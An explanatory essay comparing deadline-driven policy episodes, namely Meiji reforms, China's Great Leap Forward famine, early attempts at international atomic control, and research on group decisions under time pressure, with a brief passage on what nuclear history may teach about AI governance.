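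*The Flexible Structure of Politics in Meiji Japan* (Banno and Ohno, 2010) argues that Japan succeeded because no faction could rule alone. One group wanted industry, another foreign expeditions, a third a parliament and a fourth a constitution. Each needed allies, and a group that lost one year could return the next. The paper contrasts this with the later strongman governments of South Korea and Taiwan. Its claim that rivals rarely became permanent enemies is too generous, since Saigo died in his rebellion and samurai assassinated his main opponent, Okubo Toshimichi, a year later. But Itagaki Taisuke, who resigned alongside Saigo, later led the campaign for a parliament, and his former colleagues eventually adopted part of his programme.

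### Fifteen years become two

In November 1957, the Chinese leader Mao Zedong declared in Moscow that China would overtake Britain in 15 years, chiefly in steel. The Soviet leader had just made the same promise about the United States. Mao's premier, Zhou Enlai, and the economic planner Chen Yun had argued for a slower pace in 1956. According to *Information Distortion in Hierarchical Organizations* (Fan, Xiong and Zhou, 2016), Mao attacked them at a series of meetings in early 1958 until they confessed to their mistakes. Several cautious provincial leaders lost their posts and enthusiasts won promotion, which showed other officials that optimistic forecasts were safer to make.

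By June 1958, Mao was saying that China could pass Britain in two or three years. That August the leadership set a steel target of 10.7 million tonnes for the year, double the 1957 output. Tens of millions of people built and fed small "backyard" furnaces, and many villagers melted down their pots and tools. China reported about 11 million tonnes, of which roughly 3 million were too low in quality for industry to use.

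The Great Leap Forward was China's campaign of forced industrialisation and collective farming. Officials told farmers to plant seedlings much closer together, partly because of a Soviet theory that plants of the same species do not compete. The crowded seedlings did compete, and many died. Meanwhile, about 41 million people, a fifth of the farm workforce, left farming between 1957 and 1958.

### Record harvests on paper

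In June 1958, a commune in Henan province claimed a wheat yield of about 15 tonnes per hectare. Others soon claimed more, and by September a report from Guangdong put one rice yield at about 450 tonnes per hectare, dozens of times what a very good modern crop produces. All 22 provinces for which Fan and colleagues give figures exaggerated their 1958 grain output, by anywhere from 13 percent in Jilin to 308 percent in Shandong.

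The leaders knew some of this was false. Even after allowing for exaggeration, the vice-premier for agriculture estimated in November 1958 that the national harvest was 425 million tonnes, or 375 million at worst. The actual figure was about 200 million. Mao worried about what to do with the surplus and proposed sowing less grain. The area planted with grain fell by about a tenth in 1959.

At a party meeting at Lushan in 1959, the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, gave Mao a letter criticising the false reports and the radical policies behind them. The letter did not mention famine. Mao had Peng purged, and local officials went back to reporting large harvests. Grain output fell by 15 percent that year, but the state took at least 10 percent more grain from the countryside than in 1958 and exported a record 4.16 million tonnes.

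Other sources of information had largely disappeared. The state had closed private grain markets, so prices could not reveal a shortage, and newspapers printed the official records. Local governments controlled the statistical offices. The head of the national bureau privately advised provincial statisticians to report whatever pleased their leaders and to keep the true numbers in case Beijing asked. In Xinyang, a prefecture in Henan, at least a million people died between October 1959 and April 1960. Mao learned of the deaths in October 1960, and then asked his bodyguards to visit their home villages and tell him what they saw.

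Nationwide relief began in early 1961. The government imported grain, took less of it from the villages and sent migrants home. Deaths fell sharply that year, although the countryside had less food on average than in 1960, when the state held 16.5 million tonnes of grain. The fall in deaths suggests that an earlier response could have saved a great many people.

### Why the death estimates differ

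The demographers Ansley Coale and Judith Banister estimated that 16.5 million and 30 million people, respectively, died in the famine, and the historian Frank Dikötter estimated 45 million. Meng, Qian and Yared (2015) cite all three estimates in *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961*.

Every estimate of the death toll subtracts the deaths that would have occurred anyway, so it depends on what the researcher considers a normal year. Fan and colleagues use 1955 to 1957, while Meng and colleagues use six years before the famine and five after it. In a population of about 650 million, lowering the normal death rate by one per thousand adds about 2 million deaths to the estimate over three years. Researchers disagree more about how many deaths officials never recorded. Coale stayed close to the official data, whereas Banister corrected for heavy under-registration. Dikötter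 used party archives, in which local investigators often reported more deaths than the published statistics. Separately from the death toll, some demographers estimate that about 30 million births were lost or postponed.

### Ambition, quotas or ignorance

Several quantitative studies compare provinces to investigate what caused the famine. Kung and Chen (2011), in *The Tragedy of the Nomenklatura*, looked at officials' careers. Alternate members of the Communist Party's Central Committee could hope to become full members, with more power and privileges. Full members had little hope of rising further, because the Politburo had only about 20 seats and veterans of the revolution held most of them, as Farley (2011) summarises the argument in *Displays of Loyalty*. Alternates therefore had more reason to impress Mao by collecting extra grain.

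Kung and Chen's *The Tragedy of the Nomenklatura* found that excess grain collection was about 3 percent higher in provinces run by alternates, a difference associated with about 1.1 additional deaths per thousand people. It attributed nearly 17 percent of the excess death rate to political rank. However, in 2023 the editors of the American Political Science Review issued an expression of concern about the paper, saying that possible errors in its models and data "make the core findings unreliable". The original data are no longer available, so the percentages should carry very little weight.

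Kung (2014), in *The Emperor Strikes Back*, tested the idea again by comparing officials ranked just above and just below the line between full and alternate membership, who should otherwise have been similar. The gap in grain collection near the line was three times the average gap. This is a better design, but China had only about two dozen provinces, so few of their leaders can have been close to the line. Ambition plausibly mattered, but the size of its effect is unknown.

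Using data from 19 provinces, Meng and colleagues calculated that the countryside kept about 2,300 calories per person per day from the 1959 harvest, nearly three times the 804 calories they thought people needed to survive. That threshold is very low, but the supply also exceeded the 1,871 calories they estimated for heavy work and healthy child growth. The average village had enough food, so the distribution must have been extremely unequal. More surprisingly, death rates were higher in provinces that produced more grain per person.

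Their explanation is that the state set grain quotas in advance from expected harvests and took a larger share from productive regions. Suppose the state plans to leave everyone 200 kilograms of grain. Province A expects to harvest 400 kilograms per person and owes 200, while Province B expects 250 and owes 50. Both harvests then fall by a fifth, but the quotas stay the same. A grows 320 kilograms and keeps 120, while B grows 200 and keeps 150, so the more productive province has less to eat.

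Because officials had falsified harvest figures, Meng and colleagues also estimated production from weather, land and population. They checked the pattern across counties by counting survivors of each birth year in the 1990 census. They estimate that inflexible quotas explain 32 to 43 percent of famine deaths.

Fan and colleagues object that the quotas were flexible in other years. In 1954, when floods ruined crops in Hubei, the state cut the province's quota from 1.95 to 1.5 million tonnes and sent in 450,000 tonnes of grain. Between 1954 and 1962, the state generally collected less grain when harvests were smaller, except in 1959 and 1960. Fan and colleagues think the government failed to adjust in those two years because it didn't know how bad the harvests were. Provincial officials were already returning more grain to hungry villages in 1959, but the central government did not favour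 the worst-hit provinces until 1961.

This evidence fits a government that didn't know about the shortages, but it also fits one that put exports and cities first. Beijing received a few reports of shortages in 1959, told local officials to deal with them, and accepted their assurances that they had. Mao's government was ignorant largely because it had punished people for telling it the truth. That makes its decisions worse, since it had been warned about the false figures and could have checked them.

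### What separates the two cases

Access to foreign models does little to explain the different outcomes in Japan and China. China had Soviet advisers and the Soviet example, including the famine of 1932 and 1933, which followed forced collectivisation and killed up to 6.5 million people. China copied the policy anyway, and also took its theory of close planting from the Soviet Union. Ito told an audience in San Francisco in January 1872 that Japan would adopt the advantages of other nations and avoid their errors. His government did this imperfectly, but it sent senior people abroad to observe other countries directly.

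The kind of deadline probably mattered more. Anyone could see whether a parliament had opened in 1890, and the date left officials nine years to decide what sort of parliament it would be. Steel and grain figures are easy to fake when the officials who must meet the target also do the counting. Mao also kept moving the date closer, which left less time to find out whether the previous promise had been realistic. But Japan's leaders also decided what their promise meant, and a parliament elected by 1 percent of the population was much easier to deliver than one elected by everybody.

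The evidence is strongest for the value of honest reporting and room to revise. Ministers in Tokyo wrote to the Iwakura Mission about riots in several prefectures and enclosed critical newspaper articles. They restricted the press from 1875, but news of unrest still reached people who could change the policy. Japan's land tax, like China's quotas, did not depend on the size of the harvest. But Japanese farmers could sell crops, borrow, move and buy food, so after a bad year they more often lost their land than died. In 1884, during a recession, some of them attacked landlords over land seizures.

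Wide participation does not explain Japan's better result. Yamada (2021), in *Making reform and stability compatible with each other*, notes that Japan developed institutions favourable to growth without it. When each government began its reforms, rural people had little say over national policy, although Chinese villagers could vote for local congresses. The Japanese state could still learn that its rural people were suffering, though often only after they rioted.

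Two cases cannot establish any of these explanations. Four factors, each present or absent, can combine in 16 ways, and Japan and China show at most two of them. The countries also differed in century, population, ideology and how much food people had to spare, and they are famous because one succeeded and the other failed so badly. Comparing China in 1954 with China in 1959 is more informative, because the ruling party and the basic system of grain collection were the same. But in 1959 the communes were new and the crop failure was far more widespread, so the purge of critics was only one of several changes.

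## Atomic weapons and the first attempt at international control, 1939 to 1946

American officials began work on an atomic bomb because they feared that Germany would get one first. Germany surrendered in May 1945 without a bomb, and the United States dropped two on Japan that August. Over the next sixteen months, American and Soviet diplomats tried to agree on international control and failed. Unlike the governments of Meiji Japan and Mao's China, which had chosen their own deadlines, the Americans had to guess at theirs, because it depended on how fast Soviet engineers were working at sites Americans could not visit.

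### From Szilard's warnings to Hiroshima

German chemists discovered nuclear fission in December 1938. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist living in New York, saw that it could lead to a bomb and asked other physicists to stop publishing their results. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reports that this campaign had limited or ambiguous success. In August 1939, Szilard drafted and Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Franklin Roosevelt that Germany might build an atomic bomb. Roosevelt received it in October but did not commit to a full-scale programme, the Manhattan Project, until late 1941.

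Roosevelt kept the atomic bomb project secret from the public, nearly all of Congress and most of his own government, so very few people could plan for what would follow. The Department of Energy's official history, *First Steps Toward International Control*, describes how little planning there was. Roosevelt discussed postwar control with his science adviser, Vannevar Bush, in October 1941, but nothing came of it. In September 1944, Roosevelt and Winston Churchill secretly agreed to keep the bomb between their two countries. Later that month, Bush and the chemist James Conant proposed to Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, that all countries exchange scientific information and admit international inspectors. The advisers never sent this proposal to Roosevelt, who never showed them his agreement with Churchill.

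The Danish physicist Niels Bohr had already urged both leaders to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb and open talks. According to Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, Bohr left his meeting with Roosevelt believing he had made an impression, but he had mainly led Roosevelt to think he might be a security risk.

Harry Truman became president when Roosevelt died on 12 April 1945, and received his first full briefing on the bomb on 25 April. In a memorandum for the meeting, Stimson (1945) wrote that sharing the weapon had become "a primary question of our foreign relations". General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, reported that the first bomb should be ready around 1 August and that the target "is and was always expected to be Japan". Truman therefore had about fourteen weeks before the bomb was due, and the plans were well advanced. Historians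 disagree about whether he made a decision. Burr (2005), in *The Atomic Bomb and the End of World War II*, cites some who think Truman chose between diplomacy and force, and others who think he never questioned the assumption that the bomb would be used.

Stimson set up the Interim Committee in May to advise on the bomb's use and on postwar policy. Its members included Bush, Conant and James Byrnes, whom Truman was about to make secretary of state. On 31 May it met for five and a quarter hours. General George Marshall attended for the military. The four physicists on the Scientific Panel, Robert Oppenheimer, Enrico Fermi, Ernest Lawrence and Arthur Compton, also attended. On 1 June the committee heard from executives of four companies, including DuPont and Westinghouse, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. No serving member of Congress took part. The committee recommended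 using the bomb on Japan as soon as possible and without warning, preferably on a war plant surrounded by workers' houses. It reached no firm conclusion about postwar control, one of many items on an agenda that also included the bomb's military effects, secrecy and the problem of "undesirable scientists".

Some of the scientists most worried about the postwar world worked at the project's Chicago laboratory. Compton briefed them on 2 June, and a committee under the physicist James Franck finished its reply on 11 June. In *The Franck Report*, Franck, Hughes and colleagues (1945) argued that a surprise attack on Japan would destroy the trust needed for an agreement on international control and start an arms race. They proposed demonstrating the bomb to representatives of the United Nations in a desert or on a barren island. They added that if international control was hopeless and a race inevitable,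 the United States should still delay showing that the bomb worked, because rivals would try less hard while they were unsure.

The Scientific Panel answered five days later. In *Science Panel's Report to the Interim Committee*, Compton, Lawrence and colleagues (1945) wrote that they could "propose no technical demonstration likely to bring an end to the war" and disclaimed any special competence in political and military problems. Their answer is reasonable if the only aim was to end the war quickly. They said little about Franck's main concern, what would happen afterwards, except that some colleagues expected military use to improve international relations. Five days was also very little time to design a convincing demonstration. The Interim Committee kept to its recommendation on 21 June.

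In July, Farrington Daniels, who directed the Chicago laboratory, asked its scientists what they thought. Section chiefs showed the questions to their staff individually, and everyone voted on a single afternoon. Daniels (1945), in *Poll Results of the Chicago Scientists*, gives the counts:

| Option | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Use the bomb in whatever way would bring surrender soonest at least cost to American forces | 23 | 15% |
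| Give a military demonstration in Japan, then a new chance to surrender before full use | 69 | 46% |
| Give an experimental demonstration in the United States with Japanese representatives present, then a new chance to surrender | 39 | 26% |
| Demonstrate the bomb publicly but do not use it militarily | 16 | 11% |
| Keep the bomb as secret as possible and do not use it in this war | 3 | 2% |

The poll's most popular option, a "military demonstration in Japan", is ambiguous. It could mean bombing an empty bay, or bombing a real target once and then waiting. Only 58 of the 150 voters chose an option that clearly ruled out attacking Japan first, so the poll does not clearly show a large majority against what happened at Hiroshima, although people often read it that way. It did not become public until 1948, according to JF Ptak Science Books (2008). Szilard and 69 others also petitioned the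 president on 17 July, but Groves classified the petition and kept it from Truman, according to WGBH, an American public broadcaster.

The Interim Committee and the Scientific Panel had both recommended telling the Soviet Union about the bomb before using it. On 24 July, at the Potsdam conference, Truman walked over to Joseph Stalin without an interpreter and mentioned a new weapon of unusual destructive force, but said nothing about future talks. Stalin already knew about the project from his spies, so Truman revealed nothing new to him and did not gain his goodwill.

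### Estimating the Soviet bomb

The Americans could negotiate from a monopoly only until the Soviet Union tested its own bomb. *How Long Until Armageddon?*, by the historian Michael Gordin, collects many of the estimates of when that would happen. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) traces those made by American intelligence.

| Who | When | Estimate | Implied date |
|---|---|---|---|
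| Bush and Conant | September 1944 | 3 or 4 years | 1947 to 1948 |
| Groves | Spring 1945 | 20 years | 1965 |
| Franck's committee | June 1945 | 3 or 4 years after the first demonstration or use | 1948 to 1949 |
| Groves | September 1945 | 7 to 10 years at a peacetime pace | 1952 to 1955 |
| Szilard | October 1945 | 6 years | 1951 |
| Groves | November 1945 | 15 to 20 years, if done in complete secrecy | 1960 to 1965 |
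| Physicists Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz | 1946 | 5 years | 1951 |
| US intelligence | October 1946 | A range of dates | 1950 to 1953 |
| CIA | July 1948 | Most probable date | Mid-1953 |

The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949, four years and three weeks after Hiroshima, so Franck's committee was almost exactly right. Some scientists were less accurate. Compton said in 1948 that he wouldn't be surprised if the Soviets still had no bomb by 1970. Oppenheimer wrote the same year that they would not have one "for a long time to come", and later admitted this was a bad guess.

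Gordin notes that people with more access to secrets tended to give longer estimates of how long the Soviet Union would take to build a bomb. Groves knew that the United States and its allies controlled 97 percent of the world's known uranium. As an engineer, he also thought the hard part was building the factories, whereas many physicists thought it was the physics. He had a low opinion of Soviet industry. He knew more than anyone about Soviet spying but seems to have left it out of his estimates.

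Groves had better data than Franck's committee about existing mines, but those data left out undiscovered deposits, and almost nobody had looked for uranium before the war because it had few uses. The committee pointed out that the Soviet Union, which covered a fifth of the world's land, probably had large deposits, and concluded that the monopoly was no basis for security. The Soviets did find usable ore, though much of it was very poor.

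The physicists were partly lucky. Gordin argues that the obstacles Groves named, including the shortage of uranium and the damaged economy, were the ones that slowed the Soviet project. But Groves failed to allow for Stalin, who could force a poor country to put the bomb ahead of almost everything else. This makes the episode weaker evidence for trusting scientists over engineers than it appears from the table.

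People also rarely said what they were estimating. "Five years" could mean five years to a working reactor, a first test or a useful stockpile. Many forecasters kept saying "five years" as the years passed, so the predicted date kept getting later. Their agreement on the number was reassuring, but it hid their different and sometimes contradictory reasons for choosing it.

Steury found that the CIA's estimates of when the Soviets would test an atomic bomb became "more precise but less accurate" as analysts worked on them. In June 1947, the analysts assumed that the Soviets had at best a small pilot reactor, the stage the Americans had reached in December 1942, 31 months before they tested a bomb. Adding 31 months to June 1947 gives January 1950, which the analysts called the "absolute lower limit". The Soviets tested a bomb about four months before that date and nearly four years before mid-1953,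 which the CIA had repeated as the most probable date five days before the test.

The analysts also had evidence that should have shortened their estimate. A source at a chemical plant in Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, reported that the plant was sending the Soviet Union 30 tons of very pure calcium a month, while the United States made only 3 to 5 tons a year. Calcium this pure had no plausible use except in making uranium metal, and the shipments were enough to make up to 60 tons of uranium a month. But the analysts trusted their prewar geological surveys over the shipments, and believed the Soviets lacked the ore for a programme of that size. The responsible office wrote about 80 intelligence estimates between 1946 and 1949, and none was specifically about the Soviet bomb.

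### What rested on the estimates

Franck's committee thought the only alternative to international control was to move industry and people out of the big cities. Suppose that would have taken ten years. Groves's window of twenty years would have left ten years to spare, but the actual window was four years, which was six too few. A government that accepted Groves's estimate could have put off the decision for years, but by Franck's estimate it would already have been late.

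Truman believed in early 1946 that the American atomic monopoly would last a long time, a belief that Zaidi and Dafoe trace to Groves. One later war plan assumed that the monopoly would probably last until 1956, and some officials opposed building a system to detect Soviet tests because they saw no need for it yet. Expecting a long monopoly made an arms race seem less urgent and concessions less necessary. Byrnes had hoped in 1945 to use the monopoly to make the Soviets more manageable.

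Others insisted, and an interim detection network was running by the spring of 1949, according to the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington. Truman was able to announce the Soviet test on 23 September, less than a month after it happened, although the Soviets had said nothing. A detection system would be useful whether the test came in 1949 or 1965, so it was worth buying even though the government didn't know the date.

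A more accurate estimate might not have led to a more peaceful policy. Several American generals and commentators favoured attacking the Soviet Union before it had a bomb, and Zaidi and Dafoe think overconfidence about the American lead may have weakened the case for an attack. Good information about a rival's progress can be used to argue for striking first as well as for negotiating quickly.

Secrecy damaged decisions inside the American government too. In January 1946, military planners designated 17 Soviet cities as targets and assumed they would need 98 bombs, with another 98 in reserve. At the end of that year the country had about seven. Truman was visibly shocked when he learned in 1947 how few there were. Groves could also win arguments by telling opponents that they didn't know what he knew, and they had no way to check. Some secrecy about bomb design was clearly sensible, but it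 was much harder to justify hiding the size of the arsenal from the people planning to use it.

### A plan for international control

In December 1945, the American, British and Soviet foreign ministers agreed to set up a United Nations commission on atomic energy. Byrnes needed an American proposal, and he wanted to keep the subject away from congressional committees. In January 1946 he appointed a committee led by Dean Acheson, his deputy, and David Lilienthal, who had run a large public power authority. They turned to a small group of consultants that included Oppenheimer. The others knew little about atomic energy, so Oppenheimer taught them the basics and then drafted much of the report. They finished in March, after about two months.

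The Acheson–Lilienthal report argued that inspection alone would not work. If countries could run their own uranium mines and enrichment plants, an inspector would have to work out whether a legal plant had a secret military purpose. The report instead proposed an international Atomic Development Authority that would own all uranium mines and carry out every dangerous activity itself. Any national uranium mine would then be a violation, whatever its owner intended. The authority would spread its plants across several countries, so that if the system collapsed, no single country would be left with all of them. Countries could still run power stations, using fuel from the authority.

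This depended on "denaturing" the fuel, which meant diluting it with another isotope to make it useless for bombs. Franck's committee had expected a country to need two or three years to develop a way to reverse this, which would have given everyone else some warning. But the technique was speculative, and critics including Groves attacked it within weeks. The report conceded that denaturing was not foolproof. It also didn't say when the United States would stop making bombs or what would happen to those it already had.

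Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier whom conservatives in Congress trusted, to present the American plan. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for the report and spent about three months changing it. He presented his version on 14 June 1946. Williams (2005) quotes him telling the commission that it had to choose "between the quick and the dead". The Baruch Plan left mining and refining largely to private industry. Violators would face swift punishment, which the permanent members of the UN Security Council could not veto. The plan would begin with a survey of Soviet uranium resources. The United States would keep its bombs until the last stage, so it could learn what the Soviets had and then withdraw.

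Five days later, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. Countries would ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months, each government would punish violations under its own laws, and the Security Council veto would stay. Each government's plan required the other to give up its main advantage first.

In December 1946 the commission approved a report based on the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The abstentions effectively ended the effort, because the plan could not work without Soviet participation.

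Congress had meanwhile passed the McMahon Act, which Truman signed in August 1946. It gave control of the American atomic programme to a civilian commission instead of the military. It also tightly restricted the sharing of atomic information, even with Britain, only weeks after Baruch had offered to share it with the world in stages. Scientists had lobbied hard for civilian control and won, but this left them less time to examine the international plan. Public opinion was little help to either side. In September 1945, about 70 percent of Americans did not want to share the secret of the bomb, and 90 percent thought the country couldn't keep it for long.

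### Could an agreement have worked?

The negotiators gave up with much of the available time left, so a shortage of time does not explain the failure well. When the commission voted, the first Soviet test was still 32 months away, and American officials had lost what hope they had by the middle of 1946. A late start is a more promising explanation. Bohr wanted talks in 1944, when the two countries were still fighting Germany together. American minutes from October 1945, which the State Department later published, record Oppenheimer telling Byrnes that someone should have approached Stalin a month earlier. Nobody made a serious offer at either point, so there is no direct evidence of how Stalin would have replied.

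Less secrecy would have helped American officials make better decisions, and telling Stalin about the bomb in 1944 would have revealed little, since he had spies in the project. But openness was a problem for the Soviets, because inspections thorough enough to reassure Washington would have shown American bombers where to find Soviet plants. Zaidi and Dafoe find it hard to imagine any monitoring system that would have satisfied both governments, and this is the strongest part of their case that better policymaking would not have been enough.

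The strongest criticism of Baruch concerns his terms. Summerscales (2026), in *The Race to Nonproliferation*, writes that the Soviets were cautiously interested in the Acheson–Lilienthal report, and that Oppenheimer considered Baruch's version a negotiating position rather than a basis for agreement. Baruch's fight over the veto was also pointless, as several Americans told him at the time, because other countries could act against a treaty violator with or without the Security Council's permission. But even a milder plan would have required foreign control of Soviet mines. According to a State Department record, Oppenheimer told a member of Baruch's team in 1946 that the original proposal was "entirely incompatible with the present Russian system".

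Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that the attempt would have failed even if some of the causes had been absent. Stalin had committed himself to building a bomb after Hiroshima, and Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given it up. Zaidi and Dafoe think agreement would have required a drastic change, such as Stalin's death in 1945 or far less conflict over Europe. They acknowledge that historians know much less about Soviet decisions than American ones. Gromyko's memory after forty years is also not strong evidence, but most of what is known about Stalin supports their conclusion. Better terms would probably have made the Soviet refusal easier to interpret, but would not have prevented it.

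Governments eventually agreed on weaker controls. The International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, inspects nuclear sites but doesn't own the world's uranium. The treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons followed in 1968, six years after the Cuban missile crisis. By then, each superpower could destroy the other.

Writers on AI often use this history as a model. Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons from nuclear technology for governing AI. Critics of the comparison object that AI has uses throughout the economy, that private companies lead its development and that it is harder to detect. Hatz replies that even if the technologies are quite different, failed nuclear policies can still serve as warnings, and radical proposals such as the Acheson–Lilienthal report can widen the range of options people consider. That is fair, but Hatz selected works written to find lessons, so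 it is not surprising that they contain some. The nuclear case is good evidence of how secrecy can distort an estimate and how a new delegate can change a negotiating plan, but not of whether a treaty on AI would succeed, because it is a single case and Hiroshima had shown everyone the danger before the talks began. It may also make forecasting look easier than it is. The Americans wanted to know when one rival would copy a weapon they had already built, whereas AI forecasters, as Gordin points out, can't yet specify exactly what they are predicting.

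## What research has found about decisions made under time pressure, from 1962 on

The atomic talks of 1946 failed even though years remained to reach an agreement. In October 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union came close to nuclear war, President John Kennedy and his advisers had only days to decide what to do. They spent most of a week in secret meetings and chose a more cautious plan than most of them had favoured at first. Psychologists have since run experiments on groups making decisions under time pressure, and political scientists and public inquiries have examined how governments make them.

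### Thirteen days in October

An American spy plane photographed Soviet missile sites in western Cuba on 14 October 1962, and intelligence officers told President Kennedy on 16 October. Kennedy assembled his senior advisers in a group called ExComm, which met in secret until 22 October, according to the Arms Control Association. After those six days of deliberation, he announced a naval blockade of Cuba. On 28 October, the thirteenth day of the crisis, the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to withdraw the missiles.

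In *Thirteen Days* (1969), Attorney General Robert Kennedy, the president's brother, recalled a general feeling early in the Cuban missile crisis that an air strike was the only possible course. The Belfer Center's *Fifty Years After Cuban Missile Crisis* quotes a draft of a speech that would have announced one. GantNews identifies a briefing on the air strike as the turning point. Officials assumed that 16 missiles were ready to fire, and the Air Force couldn't promise that it had found them all or would destroy the ones it had found. A blockade was also easier to correct, since the president could still order an air strike later.

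Robert Kennedy believed that a decision within 24 hours would have been "quite different and filled with far greater risks". His memoir is not neutral. It came out after his death, with help from the president's speechwriter, according to American Diplomacy's *Robert Kennedy and the Cuban Missile Crisis* (2007), and it portrays him as a steady opponent of military action. Sheldon Stern, the first historian to hear the president's secret tapes of many of the meetings, wrote for the History News Network that they undermine this portrait. In one remark, Robert Kennedy argued that bombing was too weak, though admirers had read it as a plea against bombing.

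The evidence supports his claim about the 24 hours better than it supports his account of himself. In *The Cuban Missile Crisis, 1962*, the political scientist Alexander George quotes the president as saying that, had they decided on the first Wednesday, "I don't think we would have chosen as prudently as we finally did." George adds that officials were lucky to have time to deliberate. On 10 September, they had decided to avoid flights over western Cuba, and they reversed that decision just early enough to find the missiles before all of them were ready.

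Evidence from Soviet archives and veterans later showed how much ExComm did not know. There were about 42,000 Soviet troops in Cuba, not the roughly 10,000 its members had estimated, and they had nearly 100 short-range nuclear weapons that an invading army might have faced. On 27 October, American destroyers dropped practice depth charges near a Soviet submarine that had lost contact with Moscow. Its captain considered firing a nuclear torpedo, and a fellow officer, Vasili Arkhipov, reportedly talked him out of it.

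A Soviet missile also shot down an American spy plane that day. Robert Kennedy recalled that ExComm agreed almost unanimously to bomb the anti-aircraft sites the next morning, but the president decided to wait. The group had been meeting for eleven days by then, so long discussion had not made its members reliably cautious. A report for the US Institute of Peace suggests that the outcome might have been very different under another president. The extra days improved the first decision, but avoiding war also took the president's restraint and some luck.

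### Groupthink and threat-rigidity

Eighteen months before the missile crisis, Kennedy and many of the same advisers had approved a landing by Cuban exiles at the Bay of Pigs, which failed within three days. Robert Kennedy remembered that the group had been almost unanimous beforehand. In 1972, the American psychologist Irving Janis compared the two decisions to develop a theory of "groupthink". Members of a close-knit group can care more about staying united than about choosing well, so they keep their doubts to themselves and assume that everyone agrees. According to the summary in *Effects of Time Pressure and Informational Access on Hidden Profile Solution* (Bowman, 2002), Janis thought groupthink was most likely when a cohesive group was under stress, had a forceful leader, cut itself off from outsiders and lacked good procedures for comparing options.

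Janis knew how each case had turned out before he decided which groups had suffered from groupthink, so the cases could not test the theory. Tetlock, Peterson and colleagues (1992), in *Assessing Political Group Dynamics*, rated historians' accounts of the decisions Janis had discussed. Their ratings largely agreed with his view of which groups had decided badly. Faults in a group's structure and procedures reliably predicted bad decision-making, but cohesion and outside threats did not. This result weakens the theory's claim about stress and supports its claims about leadership and outside advice.

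In *Threat Rigidity Effects in Organizational Behavior* (1981), Staw, Sandelands and Dutton proposed that threatened people, groups and organisations all take in less information, concentrate control in fewer hands and fall back on their most familiar response. This can be useful, as when a fire crew follows a drill that suits the fire, but it becomes dangerous when the threat is new and the old response doesn't fit.

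Staw and his co-authors built this argument entirely from existing studies. *Old Habits Die Hard*, a review published in 2025, found that the theory had become popular in management research but that many researchers who used it had neglected its assumptions and core arguments. The four decades of citations therefore support the theory less than they appear to.

### Groups whose members know different things

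Much of the experimental work uses a puzzle called a hidden profile, in which the facts favour one option but no single member of the group has enough of them to see it. Bowman gave groups of three students information about two imaginary cholesterol drugs. Each student received some facts that everyone had and others that nobody else had:

| | Drug A: benefits | Drug A: problems | Drug B: benefits | Drug B: problems |
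|---|---|---|---|---|
| On one student's sheet | 7 | 4 | 4 | 7 |
| On all three sheets combined | 9 | 12 | 12 | 9 |

After reading their own sheets, 87 percent of the students preferred Drug A. In a separate sample that read all the facts, 82 percent preferred Drug B. A group could find the better drug only if its members told each other the facts that only they knew.

Lu, Yuan and McLeod (2012) combined 65 studies of hidden profiles, puzzles in which each member of a group holds some facts that the others lack, and the group must pool them to identify the best option. These groups were eight times less likely to reach the best decision than groups whose members all had the full information, according to *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing*, a later study that used the same kind of puzzle. Groups that pooled more of their unique facts tended to choose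 better. Nicholson, Hopthrow and colleagues (2021), in *'I've Just Been Pretending I Can See This Stuff!'*, give the correlation as 0.56, which is large for this kind of research. Differences in pooling can therefore account statistically for about 31 percent of the variation in decision quality, though abler groups may simply be better at both pooling and deciding.

The order of discussion also matters. Nicholson and colleagues describe an experiment in which 40 percent of groups that exchanged facts before preferences solved a puzzle, compared with 7 percent of groups that stated their preferences first. A leader's known preference may have a similar effect. Robert Kennedy often saw advisers change their opinions to suit his brother and, later, President Lyndon Johnson. He once agreed on a recommendation with a cabinet officer, then watched the officer argue vigorously against it minutes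 later. He remembered ExComm as different, because its members disagreed openly.

After the Bay of Pigs, he suggested appointing a devil's advocate whenever nobody disagreed. Experiments give this idea mixed support. In one study that Nicholson and colleagues cite, assigning each member an option to defend brought out more facts that not every member knew, but did not improve the decisions. In another, devil's advocates improved the decisions but caused more personal friction.

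### What hurry adds

Kelly and Karau (1999) told some groups of three to choose a drug as quickly as possible and others to take all the time they needed. Time pressure improved decisions when members initially favoured the right drug, and worsened them when members mildly favoured the wrong one. It also seemed to improve decisions when members strongly favoured the wrong drug, but this result was not statistically significant. In an earlier dissertation, *Group interaction and group decision-making*, Karau had found almost the reverse, with time pressure leading to worse decisions only when initial agreement on the wrong drug was strong.

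Bowman thought the 1999 experiment had created little time pressure, because even the hurried groups reported feeling little. Those groups had also imagined reporting to the company's president, which may have made them more careful. Bowman's own experiment used 354 students in 118 groups. Groups that chose correctly could enter a lottery for a $60 prize, but in the hurried condition only the fastest of them qualified. In some groups, members had to rely on memory. In others, they kept their fact sheets, and in others still, each member's sheet had underlining beneath the facts that no other member had.

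| During the discussion | Hurried groups choosing the better drug | Unhurried groups choosing the better drug |
|---|---|---|
| Memory only | 19% (of 16) | 20% (of 15) |
| Fact sheets | 23% (of 30) | 45% (of 29) |
| Fact sheets with unique facts underlined | 43% (of 14) | 71% (of 14) |

Altogether, 16 of the 60 hurried groups and 26 of the 58 unhurried groups chose the better drug. The overall difference was statistically significant, but the differences within individual rows were not, so their exact sizes are uncertain. Underlining the unique facts helped hurried groups about as much as extra time helped groups with ordinary sheets. Extra time made almost no difference to groups that relied on memory, presumably because they had forgotten many of the facts they needed to discuss.

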